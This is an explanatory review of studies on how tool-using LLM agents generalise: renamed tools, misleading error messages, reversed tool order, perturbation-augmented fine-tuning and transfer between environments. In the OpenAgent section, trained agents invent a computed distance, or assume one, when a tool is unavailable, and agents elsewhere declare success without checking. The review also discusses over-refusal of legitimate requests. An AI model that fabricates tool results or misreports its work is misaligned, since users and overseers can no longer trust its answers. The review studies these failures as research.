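The test, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), runs on existing benchmarks. A small program between the agent and the environment renames each action in the instructions and replies, and it translates the agent's calls back to the old names before the environment receives them. The tasks stay the same, as do the actions' descriptions and effects. If the agent uses an old name, the program rejects the call with an error, such as "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead."

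The agent attempts the tasks under three sets of names. The original names give the score s₀. Synonyms, such as `find` for `search`, give s₁, and several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning. Symbols such as `z1` and `z2` give s₂. They mean nothing, so the agent has to rely on the descriptions. The result is the average change:

$$\Delta=\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}-s_0$$

A negative Δ means that the agent did worse under the new names. (The paper's method section subtracts in the opposite order, so there a positive gap is the bad result.)

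Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from two public collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The largest drop was in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online store with only two actions, `search` and `click`. AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories, scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols, so its Δ was −57.4. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.3 to 44.3 with synonyms and 38.3 with symbols.

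That comparison is between different models, because the AgentBench results do not include Llama 2 before its fine-tuning. The AgentGym results are better evidence because the researchers fine-tuned four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and tested each one before and after. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, with the scores for the two sets of new names averaged.

| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
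|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 |
| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 |

In WebShop, about 90% of the gain from training remained after the renaming. In ScienceWorld, the gain fell from 26 points to 10. In ALFWorld, training added 5 points under the original names, but under the new names the trained model scored 12.5 points below the untrained one. Three of the four trained models scored below their untrained versions on ALFWorld after the renaming.

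In the ALFWorld trajectories, a trained agent kept issuing `go to` after the environment had told it to use `navigate to`. In ScienceWorld with synonyms, Gemma3-4B used an old name 0.15 times per task before training and 13.2 times after it. The agent also failed to recover from these errors, although it only had to copy the correct name from the error message.

Gu and colleagues propose that agents learn what tools do when they have few tools and many examples, and rely on names when they have many tools and few examples. Some results fit this. ScienceWorld has 26 actions and ALFWorld 13, and both showed large losses. WebShop scores held up in AgentGym, which supplied 3,930 training trajectories for it, but collapsed in AgentBench, which supplied 351. AgentGym's weather environment doesn't fit, because it has 19 actions and only 311 trajectories, yet the trained agents almost never used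 an old name there. The proposal is plausible, but nobody has varied the number of tools or examples while holding the rest fixed. Some of the tests are also small. The weather test has only 20 tasks, so each one is worth 5 points.

### Interface Reliance

PIPE removes the old names. Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. They list each action under its original name and a synonym, state that the two are equivalent, and count the calls. If the agent makes o_k calls by original name and s_k by synonym in task k, its Interface Reliance over K tasks is

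$$\text{IR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{o_k+\alpha}{s_k+\alpha}\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A mean of 1 indicates no overall preference, and a mean of 3 indicates roughly three calls by original name for each call by synonym. Agents may favour whichever name comes first in the prompt, so the researchers run every task twice, reversing the order the second time.

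Suppose an agent completes one task with a single call by synonym and another with 20 calls by original name. The ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. Their ordinary average is 10.75, nearly all of it due to the longer task. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 21) ≈ 3.2, which reduces the longer task's influence but does not remove it. If both tasks had taken one call, the geometric mean would have been 1, because the agent used each name in one task.

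In AgentBench's ALFWorld, AgentLM's reliance was 15.5 for the middle-sized model (here listed as 13B) and 9.9 for the 70B model, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In this environment, PIPE renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that introduce the parts of the agent's output, so the high values reflect a strong formatting habit rather than reliance on the names of household actions. The ScienceWorld figures do concern actions, and Gemma3-4B's reliance there rose from 0.88 before training to 7.69 after it.

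In AgentBench's WebShop, where AgentLM's score collapsed, its reliance was only 1.00 for the middle-sized model and 0.93 for the 70B model. An agent can have no preference between two names when both are available and still fail when the familiar one is removed. A reliance of 1 can also mean that the agent made no countable calls in a task, since the ratio is then α/α. The middle-sized model's reliance stayed at 1.00 for all three values of α that the researchers tried, which fits either explanation, so developers should report the raw number of calls alongside the index. A high value doesn't prove that an agent learned a shortcut from fine-tuning either. In AgentBench's operating-system environment, GPT-3.5 had a reliance of 2.72, about twice that of the middle-sized AgentLM.

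Reliance can also rise and fall during training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over a set of AgentBench trajectories and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, early training raised the score under the original names, lowered it under the new names and increased reliance. With more training, the score under the new names recovered and reliance fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment. In a separate experiment on ScienceWorld, neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma3-4B recovered in eight passes. A developer who uses only scores under the original names to choose which version to deploy may therefore pick one saved when reliance was highest. Developers can avoid this by also running the renamed test on every saved version.

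### Other reasons for a lower score

GPT-5-mini was not trained on AgentBench trajectories for this study, but its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 when symbols replaced the action names, compared with 34.2 when synonyms did. Symbols can therefore make this environment much harder even for a model without AgentLM's fine-tuning, so AgentLM's sharp drop with synonyms is better evidence of a shortcut than its drop with symbols. However, synonyms also reduced GPT-5-mini's score in AgentGym's version of WebShop, from 21.9 to 6.7.

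*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) separated the possible causes in a related setting, where models write specifications in TLA⁺, a formal language for describing how software systems behave. Renaming every identifier lowered Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers from 28% to 18%. Most of that drop came from the grader, which required exact names that the task description often left out. Grading the specifications by behaviour reduced the drop to about 3 points. The researchers then fine-tuned two models on known halves of the tasks. On the half left out of a model's fine-tuning, renaming still lowered scores by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B. Unfamiliar names can therefore make a task harder even when the model has not memorised it in fine-tuning.

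For an agent, the untrained model's drop in score can be used to estimate this extra difficulty. In ScienceWorld, renaming lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points before training and 22.9 points after. The difference, 15.9 points, is a fairer estimate than the full 22.9 of how much training increased the model's dependence on names. The subtraction works poorly when the untrained model scores close to zero.

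The choice of new names matters too. *Lomekwi* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to discover how unfamiliar tools work, replaces labels to stop models from relying on prior knowledge. When the new labels were pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" and "varmkey", Claude Opus invented a fantasy game around them, including hints and objects that did not exist. The satellite-image benchmark *EO-Gym* (2026) changes only the beginning of each tool name, so that `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. An agent that passes may still depend on the familiar part of the name. Coding agents face the same problem with variable and function names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that models became worse at predicting a program's output when researchers disguised its names, although the names have no effect on what the program does.

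Models also acquire preferences for certain tool names during general training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the list of tools from 300 requests and asked six models ten times which tool they would call. On average, a model's most common choice made up 61% to 78% of its answers. They then restored the tools but replaced the right one with an equivalent tool that had a different name. Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or non-existent tool for 22.7% of requests with the original tool and 50.4% with the replacement. For four recent, stronger models, the error rate rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. Sensitivity to names is therefore not limited to small models or those fine-tuned on agent trajectories, so a developer who uses a strong model without further training still has reason to run a renaming test.

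### OpenAgent: changes beyond the name

Renaming is the mildest change the refund agent could meet. Lv and colleagues, whose four kinds of shift appeared earlier, tested harsher changes in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, using a setting they call OpenAgent. They built a simulated service with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and others return distances or ticket prices. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so a model cannot answer from memory.

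The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways, with 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks drawn from separate parts of the database. One version learned by SFT on successful trajectories for 800 steps. The other learned by GRPO for 280 steps, with a reward made up of 80% for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. Both had similar computing budgets and trained until their scores levelled off. The tests fall into four tiers:

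- perception, where requests, tool names or descriptions change
- interaction, where replies change
- reasoning, where the tools' rules or order change
- internalisation, where tasks become impossible or move to another subject

The researchers mostly report the percentage change from each saved version's own score in the unchanged setting, which they call "closed". Two versions with the same percentage change can solve very different shares of the tasks, so the table gives those shares.

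| Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Price tool has a random name | 21.6% | 66.8% | 79.2% |
| Price tool keeps its name but not its function | 20.6% | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Price tool returns nothing | 18.1% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Price tool's error names a replacement | 23.2% | 48.9% | 88.5% |
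| Lookups run in reverse order | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

The untrained model's score also fell in every row. With a random name on the price tool, it lost 26% of its original score, compared with 19% for the SFT model and 13% for the GRPO model. Part of the drop therefore comes from the changed tasks being harder. Both trained models still solved more tasks than the untrained one in all these tests. Many tasks don't need the price tool, so the averages understate how much changing it lowers scores on the tasks that do.

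### Renamed and misleading tools

Small changes to a tool's name could hurt performance more than reasonable synonyms did. When the researchers renamed `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, the SFT model's score fell from 82.3% to 78.5%. When they only inserted a digit, making it `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the score fell to 66.9%. The SFT model probably wrote the original name it had learned in training, so the call failed. The GRPO model solved 90.9% of tasks with the inserted digit.

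In a harder test, a tool kept its familiar name but its description changed. The price tool now calculated only service fees, and a tool with an unfamiliar name gave the ticket prices. The SFT model used the old tool about five times as often as the GRPO model and nearly fifteen times as often as the untrained one. An agent could make the same mistake with the shoe shop's `create_refund` if that tool began to issue store credit. PIPE would not detect this mistake, because its translated calls always do what the old ones did.

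Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method. SFT rewards the model for reproducing recorded tool names, while RL penalises failed attempts and so encourages the model to read the descriptions. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because an RL agent that memorised the original names would also have earned full reward in training. RL may instead have changed the model less, leaving more of its original ability to read instructions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. RL did worse than SFT when the researchers buried the request in irrelevant text, which is a common problem. The GRPO model lost 30 points and the SFT model lost 7.

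### Error messages: missed, or noticed and overridden

Changing the format of replies had almost no effect on either trained model. Changing their content did. In one test, a tool returned an error that named a replacement tool, and the researchers measured how readily the model switched. Their Active Exploration Score is

$$\text{AES}=e^{-(n-1)}$$

where n is the number of invalid attempts with the old tool. One attempt gives a score of 1, two give 0.37 and three give 0.14. Taken literally, the formula would also give 1 to an agent that makes one failed call and then invents an answer. The SFT model often did exactly this and scored close to zero, so the published scores probably count attempts without a switch as zero.

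When the distance tool's error named a replacement, the untrained model scored 0.99, the SFT model 0.12 and the GRPO model 0.99. SFT had removed an ability the model already had. It had the same effect when an error message required a new parameter value ("Requires mode=3"). The untrained model scored 0.95 and the SFT model 0. In one trajectory, the SFT model repeated the message correctly but then looked up an unrelated phone number. The GRPO model changed the value and tried again.

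This pattern fits the data each method used. In the SFT recordings, every reply showed that the previous call had worked, so a model can reproduce them perfectly without checking replies for errors. During RL, the model made invalid calls of its own and received error codes. Attempts in which it ignored the codes tended to fail, and GRPO made the actions in those attempts less probable.

However, RL's advantage depended on clear guidance. When the price tool returned nothing but another tool could have supplied the answer, the GRPO model solved 50.0% of tasks and the SFT model 45.8%. The refund agent gets the same kind of empty reply at the furniture shop, and this experiment gives little reason to expect RL at the shoe shop to prepare it for that.

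In the impossible tasks, either the request lacked necessary information or an essential tool failed with no alternative, and the correct response was to say so. The untrained model refused in 12.2% of tasks with a fatal tool error, the SFT model in 0.2%, and the GRPO model's refusal rate was also low. The two trained models failed differently when the distance tool reported that it was unavailable. The SFT model wrote that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The GRPO model acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, but assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer.

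Noticing an error is not enough because the reward favored guessing over refusing. Every training task had a correct answer, so a refusal could never earn the 80% of the reward that depended on correctness, while a guess occasionally could. Whenever at least one attempt in a GRPO group succeeded, a refusal in that group received a below-average reward and became less probable. Lv and colleagues give a similar account, though they did not test it by adding impossible tasks and a reward for refusing them.

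To check whether the artificial tools caused these failures, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap and retrained both models. The main patterns remained, including the SFT model's failure to follow redirections and both models' tendency not to refuse. Testing one real tool is a limited check, but the result makes the simulated replies a less likely cause.

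### Reversed order

In training, the tools looked up a place's coordinates from its name, its phone number from its coordinates, and its name from its phone number. One reasoning test reversed this cycle, so that a name led directly to a phone number, and the tool descriptions stated the new order. The SFT model's score fell from 82.3% to 39.7% and the GRPO model's from 91.4% to 43.6%. Each lost about 52% of its original score, while the untrained model lost 31%. At 400 training steps, the SFT model solved 13.4% of the reversed tasks, fewer than the untrained model's 20.2%.

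Both training methods had reinforced a single order of tool calls. In SFT, the model copied that order from the recordings. During RL, only attempts that followed it could succeed, so the model was never rewarded for working out the order from the descriptions. In many trajectories, models planned as if the old connections still existed. The GRPO model also made fewer calls per task, 1.8 instead of 2.7, which suggests that it often stopped before it had the information it needed.

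The RL-trained GRPO model did cope with smaller changes to the rules. When the ticket price tool began to return a tenth of the full price instead of half, the GRPO model's score did not fall, while the SFT model's dropped by 16%. In one trajectory, the SFT model cited the new rate but divided incorrectly, answering 94.0 with the correct price, 188, in brackets. When the researchers added a tool that combined two steps, the GRPO model sometimes used it as a shortcut. These changes affected one step, whereas the reversal made the whole learned sequence wrong.

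In another test, the researchers replaced places with medical facilities and renamed every tool, but each new tool corresponded exactly to an old one. The GRPO model kept 96% of its score, the untrained model 91% and the SFT model 72%. Since the structure stayed the same, this test is closer to a thorough renaming than to a move to an environment with different rules.

### Training on disturbed trajectories

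Lv and colleagues propose perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT) to address SFT's shortcomings. The developer takes successful trajectories, changes some of them (by default, 30% of the training data) and trains on the mixture. There are three types of change. Feedback changes insert an unexpected reply, such as a redirection to another tool, followed by the right correction. Solvability changes insert a fatal error and end the trajectory with a refusal. Name changes rewrite the names and descriptions of tools. These disturbances are artificial, but a developer can also train on the agent's own failed attempts.

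The researchers ran PAFT on one difficult test from each tier. The first three result columns give the percentage change from the closed-setting score, and the last gives the share of impossible tasks that the model refused. All the trained models in the table had 800 steps of SFT.

| Training data | Misleading tool | Redirected tool | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
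| Clean trajectories only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Feedback changes only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Solvability changes only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Name changes only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three, 20% of data | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4% |
| All three, 30% of data | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| All three, 40% of data | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4% |

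Each type of change mainly repaired the matching weakness. Practice with unexpected replies restored the model's ability to follow a redirection but did not teach it to refuse, and refusal examples did the opposite. This supports the view that the SFT model ignored errors because its data contained none. It is more surprising that name changes helped with reversed order, since they don't alter the order of any tools. Perhaps they taught the model to read the descriptions, which also contain the new order. A mixing ratio of 20% was worse than 30% on all four tests, but 30% and 40% differed by at most a few points, and those differences may not hold if the training is repeated.

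The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the table's figures for redirected tools and reversed order don't match the paper's detailed results. For the model trained on clean data, the loss under reversed order is 28% in the table but 52% in the detailed results. For the untrained model, the figures are 8.5% and 31%. The comparison between types of training data is probably more reliable than any single number.

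The paper also doesn't give closed-setting scores for the PAFT models. A loss of 4.1% could mean a fall from 80% to 76.7% or from 60% to 57.5%, so a developer can't tell whether PAFT made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The missing scores matter because after 200 steps the PAFT model's reported change on misleading tools was +28.6%. A model should not do better with misleading tools, so either its closed-setting score was unusually low or the researchers compared its result with a different model's score.

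The tests also resemble the training. Lv and colleagues generated the training changes without reference to the specific patterns in the test set, but their feedback changes include redirections to other tools, and their solvability changes consist of fatal errors. Two of the four tests use these same kinds of event. Good results on those two show that the model can handle new examples of a disturbance it has practised. Reversed order is the better test of an unfamiliar disturbance, and the full method still lost the most on it.

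Qi and colleagues tested five other methods for reducing wrong tool calls, each tuned with the original tool names. All five reduced errors under those names but increased them when an equivalent tool had a new name. One of them, PALADIN, trains on trajectories with injected faults. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the rate of wrong tool choices from 22.7% to 15.4% with the original names but raised it from 50.4% to 54.6% with new ones. Training on faults can thus make a model rely more on familiar names, which may be why PAFT needs its name changes as well.

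### Refusing too often

The PAFT model refuses 99.6% of impossible tasks but still solves most of the redirected tasks it could solve before, so it isn't simply refusing everything. But the study counts refusals only on impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often the model wrongly refuses solvable ones. It also doesn't report how PAFT models respond when another tool is available but an ordinary error message doesn't name it. A model that has learned to stop at fatal errors may then stop too soon.

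Even a modest rate of wrongful refusals could outweigh the benefit. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refund requests are impossible, and the agent refuses all of them. If it also refuses 10% of the other 950, it turns away 95 customers who were entitled to a refund, almost twice as many as it correctly refuses.

A developer can test for this with pairs of tasks in which the tool gives the same reply but the agent should respond differently. For example, the furniture shop's empty reply could result from a skipped eligibility check in one task and an expired return period in the other. An agent that always refuses gets half of these tasks right, as does one that always continues. Only an agent that makes another call to find the cause can get them all right.

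## What happens when an agent trained in one environment meets another

Renamed tools and faulty replies each change one part of an environment that the agent otherwise knows. If the refund agent moved from the shoe shop to a clinic, its records, rules, calls and replies would all change. Xi and colleagues measured the effect of such a move by training an agent in one environment and testing it in four others.

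### Five environments, 20 moves

All five environments use text, but they require different skills. WebShop and ALFWorld are the simulated store and household from the renaming tests. In SearchQA, the agent looks up facts to answer questions. In TextCraft, it combines ingredients into Minecraft items, and in BabyAI, it moves around a grid to find an object.

The researchers used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each environment. They tested every copy in all five environments, with up to 20 turns per attempt and eight attempts per task. The table gives the 7B scores, with the training environment in bold. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so their scores may differ from the share of tasks completed.

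| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained) | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 | |
| ALFWorld | **92.00** | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | **88.79** | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 47.07 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 38.30 | +6.65 |
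| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | **86.50** | +4.75 |

On average, a 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The 3B models gained 50.7 and 3.3 points. Training carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. When the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

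The averages hide large differences. For the BabyAI-trained model, the average change elsewhere is

$$\frac{(10.25-28.59)+(29.41-31.19)+(39.25-33.63)+(28.13-26.56)}{4}=\frac{-18.34-1.78+5.62+1.57}{4}\approx-3.23$$

WebShop alone makes this figure negative, since the other three changes average +1.8.

Results vary as much by test environment as by training environment. Training in other environments raised BabyAI scores by an average of 10.6 points but lowered ALFWorld scores by 1.4. BabyAI accounts for more than 60% of the gains outside the training environments, and excluding it from the tests cuts the average gain from 3.4 to 1.7 points. A developer who reads that an agent "generalises" to new environments should therefore check which environments the average includes.

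Fifteen of the 20 moves between environments improved the score, but several of the changes are only a point or two, and the test sets have between 90 and 400 tasks. The study doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs. Its models date from 2024 and belong to one family, and the researchers used one RL algorithm with mostly default settings. The evidence for a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments is convincing for models like these, but the exact gain for a particular pair of environments is much less certain, and a stronger model might transfer differently.

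### The fall from 28.59 to 10.25

After training on BabyAI, the 7B model lost 64% of its WebShop score. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's interface, which ends each observation with a list of currently valid actions, such as "turn left", "pickup red ball 1" and "go to green key 1". No other environment in the study provides such a list at every step.

According to the paper, the agent learns to choose from a list of available actions and gets less practice at working out for itself what it can do. RL reinforces this habit because the list is always present and correct in training. In WebShop, the agent has to write its own search query and infer from the page which buttons it can click. Without a list, it produces invalid actions, and its ability to plan over many steps has also declined.

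The drop probably wasn't a fluke of one training run, because when the researchers gave BabyAI training to a model already trained in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. It is less certain that dependence on the list caused the drop. The 3B model trained with the same list, and its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50, but its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. If dependence on the list were the main problem, its WebShop score should have fallen too.

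BabyAI also differs from WebShop in ways unrelated to the list. Its tasks are short, and training makes agents finish them quickly. After training on the easier BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed an average of 4.2 turns, down from 10.8. An agent that learns to act on the first promising object could do worse in WebShop, where it should compare several products before buying one. The transfer table is not enough to distinguish this possible effect from dependence on the list.

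### Removing only the list

Two students in a Stanford course tried to separate them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI twice with GRPO, once with the list at every turn and once with only some general examples of actions in the initial prompt. The tasks and training settings were the same. They tested both versions in BabyAI, with and without the list, and in ALFWorld.

| | BabyAI with list | BabyAI without list | ALFWorld |
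|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.3% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Trained with list | 32.1% | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| Trained without list | 32.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% |

Within BabyAI, the results suggest that the model trained with the list doesn't depend strongly on it. Removing the list lowered that model's score by 4.8 points, about as much as for the model trained without it (4.2) and less than for the untrained model (8.5). Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld didn't help either trained model.

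The students' experiment can't establish their conclusion that the list does not cause the failure to transfer. A score of 1.3% in ALFWorld is one solved game out of 80, so the model had almost no room to get worse. They didn't test WebShop or the 7B model, where the collapse occurred. Their untrained model also scored far below the 61.8 in BabyAI and 13.2 in ALFWorld that Xi and colleagues recorded for the same model, so the two setups must differ in some important way. BabyAI has a `check available actions` command, which may have let the model trained without the list get one anyway.

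Their alternative explanation is that BabyAI teaches an agent to act on the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld game, the trained agent had to heat an apple. It found none in the fridge, picked up a potato instead and kept trying to use it. But the untrained model did equally badly overall, so this example doesn't show that BabyAI training caused the mistake.

The course report deserves little weight against the larger study because it used one training run per condition and 50 BabyAI test games. Its gain of about 5 points from training could be due to chance. But its design is good, and the larger study has no similar experiment. The cause of the collapse is still unknown, but repeating the experiment with the 7B model, WebShop as the test and several runs per condition would show whether the list matters.

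### Replies that give the agent nothing to work with

ALFWorld and SearchQA were the hardest environments to transfer to. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict checks on actions and sparse feedback. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens." An agent gets this reply if it tries to heat food it isn't holding, and also if it writes `refrigerator 1` when the game calls the object `fridge 1`, so it can't tell from the reply whether it needs a different action or only a different name.

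An agent trained in ALFWorld has had thousands of chances to learn which actions work, but a new agent has to discover them from replies that rule out one action without suggesting another. The refund agent has the same problem when the furniture shop returns an empty reply. By contrast, in Gu and colleagues' renaming tests, the error contained the correct name.

TextCraft has both strict checks and sparse rewards, yet agents trained elsewhere still gained an average of 4.2 points there, so these features can't be the whole explanation. The wording of the environment's replies may matter more. A simple test would be to give ALFWorld specific error messages and leave everything else unchanged.

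Similarity between environments helps, but not equally in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the largest gain of the 20 moves. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and chose a product from the wrong category, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details and found the right product. But training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points. Finding a product that matches a description may take only some of the skills needed to answer a factual question, and SearchQA also requires an exact answer.

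### How the failures change

The researchers had GPT-5-mini sort failed attempts into eight types, such as misread instructions, invalid actions and guesses. "Confirmation bias", where an agent decides that it has succeeded and stops checking, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting. The clearest change was in WebShop, where contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained on it and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. Agents new to WebShop apparently lost track of what they had found in its long pages.

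Another failure in unfamiliar environments was repetition. In one SearchQA example, the agent trained in SearchQA and the one trained in ALFWorld both failed on their first search. The SearchQA-trained agent made its query more specific and eventually recovered, while the ALFWorld-trained agent kept sending nearly identical queries and getting the same results.

These percentages are shares of failures, so a mistake's share can fall even as the mistake becomes more common. In SearchQA, guesses made up 23.8% of failures for agents trained there and 21.2% for the others. If those shares apply to the 7B models, whose failure rates were about 54% and 69%, roughly 13% of all attempts by the first group and 15% by the second failed through guessing. The comparison also doesn't show how many of these mistakes the untrained model already made. A developer could measure the effect of training by sorting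 the untrained model's failures in the same way and counting each type per attempt.

### Succeeding more often on fewer tasks

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* that continuing RL in a new environment where an agent scores poorly can raise pass@1 while reducing the number of tasks the agent can solve at all. They call an environment "new" if it is unfamiliar from the model's original training on text. They trained and tested their agents in the same game, so most of their results concern learning in an unfamiliar environment, not transfer from one environment to another.

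They studied three puzzles: Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid with holes in it; and Sudoku. To measure familiarity, they calculated the model's perplexity on text descriptions of the puzzles. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, this is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 7 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A Sokoban square can hold seven different symbols, so random guessing among them would give a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban, compared with 6.0 on the ordinary-language descriptions in ALFWorld and 11.7 on those in WebShop.

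The researchers then trained four models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters with PPO, an older RL algorithm that uses a second model to estimate expected rewards. The table gives results for the 1.5B model. "SPA" is their proposed remedy.

| | Sokoban pass@1 | Sokoban pass@8 | FrozenLake pass@1 | FrozenLake pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.3% | 47.3% | 17.2% | 49.2% |
| RL | 25.6% | 34.0% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
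| RL with coordinates added | 52.7% | 53.9% | 27.6% | 34.8% |
| SPA | 59.8% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 75.0% |

In FrozenLake, RL made the model more consistent on a smaller set of boards. The untrained model solved almost half of the boards at least once in eight attempts, but after RL it solved fewer than a third. Its rough success rate on the boards it could solve, calculated by dividing pass@1 by pass@8, rose from 35% to 72%. The calculation is exact only if both scores come from the same eight attempts.

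Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. They argue that a model that understands the game poorly finds a narrow route that sometimes earns a reward, and RL makes that route more likely and others less likely. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where the model understood the descriptions from the start, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together.

The pattern varied between environments and over the course of training. In FrozenLake, pass@1 rose and pass@8 fell for all four models. In Sokoban, pass@8 rose for two models and barely changed for a third. During Sokoban training, pass@k rose for about the first 400 steps and fell over the next 600. A developer who tests saved versions with several attempts per task could catch the decline before training ends.

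### Learning what actions do before learning to win

SPA (Self-Experience Agent) adds two steps before ordinary RL. First, software adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to each Sokoban board, which cut the model's perplexity from 163.9 to 19.6. Second, the untrained model plays the game and, before each move, describes the current board and predicts the next one. Software replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true boards, and SFT trains the model on the corrected records, so that it practises predicting the effects of its actions before RL rewards it for winning.

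Several variations support this explanation for the gain. When the researchers kept the model's own mistaken descriptions in the SFT data, Sokoban pass@1 after RL fell from 59.8% to 39.2%. With SFT data from random moves, it was 20.2%. A single pass over the SFT data gave 29.2%, compared with 52.7% for RL with coordinates and no SFT, so too little SFT can be worse than none.

SPA needs access to the true state of the environment. A simulated shop could provide this, since software can read the order record after each call. An agent could then practise predicting how `open_return` will change that record. However, the study didn't test transaction APIs, and its figures come from single training runs.

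The remedy, SPA, also failed the one test of transfer between games. A model trained with SPA in Sokoban scored 15.9% at pass@1 and 49.2% at pass@8 in FrozenLake, compared with 17.2% and 49.2% for the untrained model.

### AppWorld's unfamiliar apps

AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, is closer to the refund agent's work. Its "normal" test set uses apps that appear in training, while its "challenge" set requires Amazon or Gmail. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* reports that these two apps are absent from both the training and development sets, so a developer who uses the development set to choose a version of the agent won't see how it handles them before the test.

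Challenge tasks also involve more apps and calls. *TabAgent* (2026) reports averages of 2.0 apps and 10.5 different calls per challenge task, compared with 1.5 apps and 8.2 calls per normal task. Challenge tasks use up to six apps and normal tasks up to three. A drop in performance from the normal set to the challenge set therefore reflects longer tasks as well as unfamiliar apps.

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), an early RL study on AppWorld, trained a 32B Qwen2.5 model and found that it learned to consult the apps' documentation, which should also help with new apps. The model scored 72.6% on the leaderboard's normal set and 47.2% on the challenge set. Much smaller models in newer studies do as well or better.

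In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on transfer because they tested the untrained models on both sets. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 tasks, and each GRPO figure is the average of three training runs.

| Model | Test set | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Normal | 17.8% | 19.9% | 66.3% | +48.5 |
| 4B | Challenge | 10.7% | 10.0% | 46.5% | +35.8 |
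| 9B | Normal | 19.5% | 31.7% | 72.8% | +53.3 |
| 9B | Challenge | 12.6% | 20.1% | 60.8% | +48.2 |
| 35B | Normal | 37.3% | 49.8% | 75.0% | +37.7 |
| 35B | Challenge | 27.8% | 31.6% | 66.7% | +38.9 |

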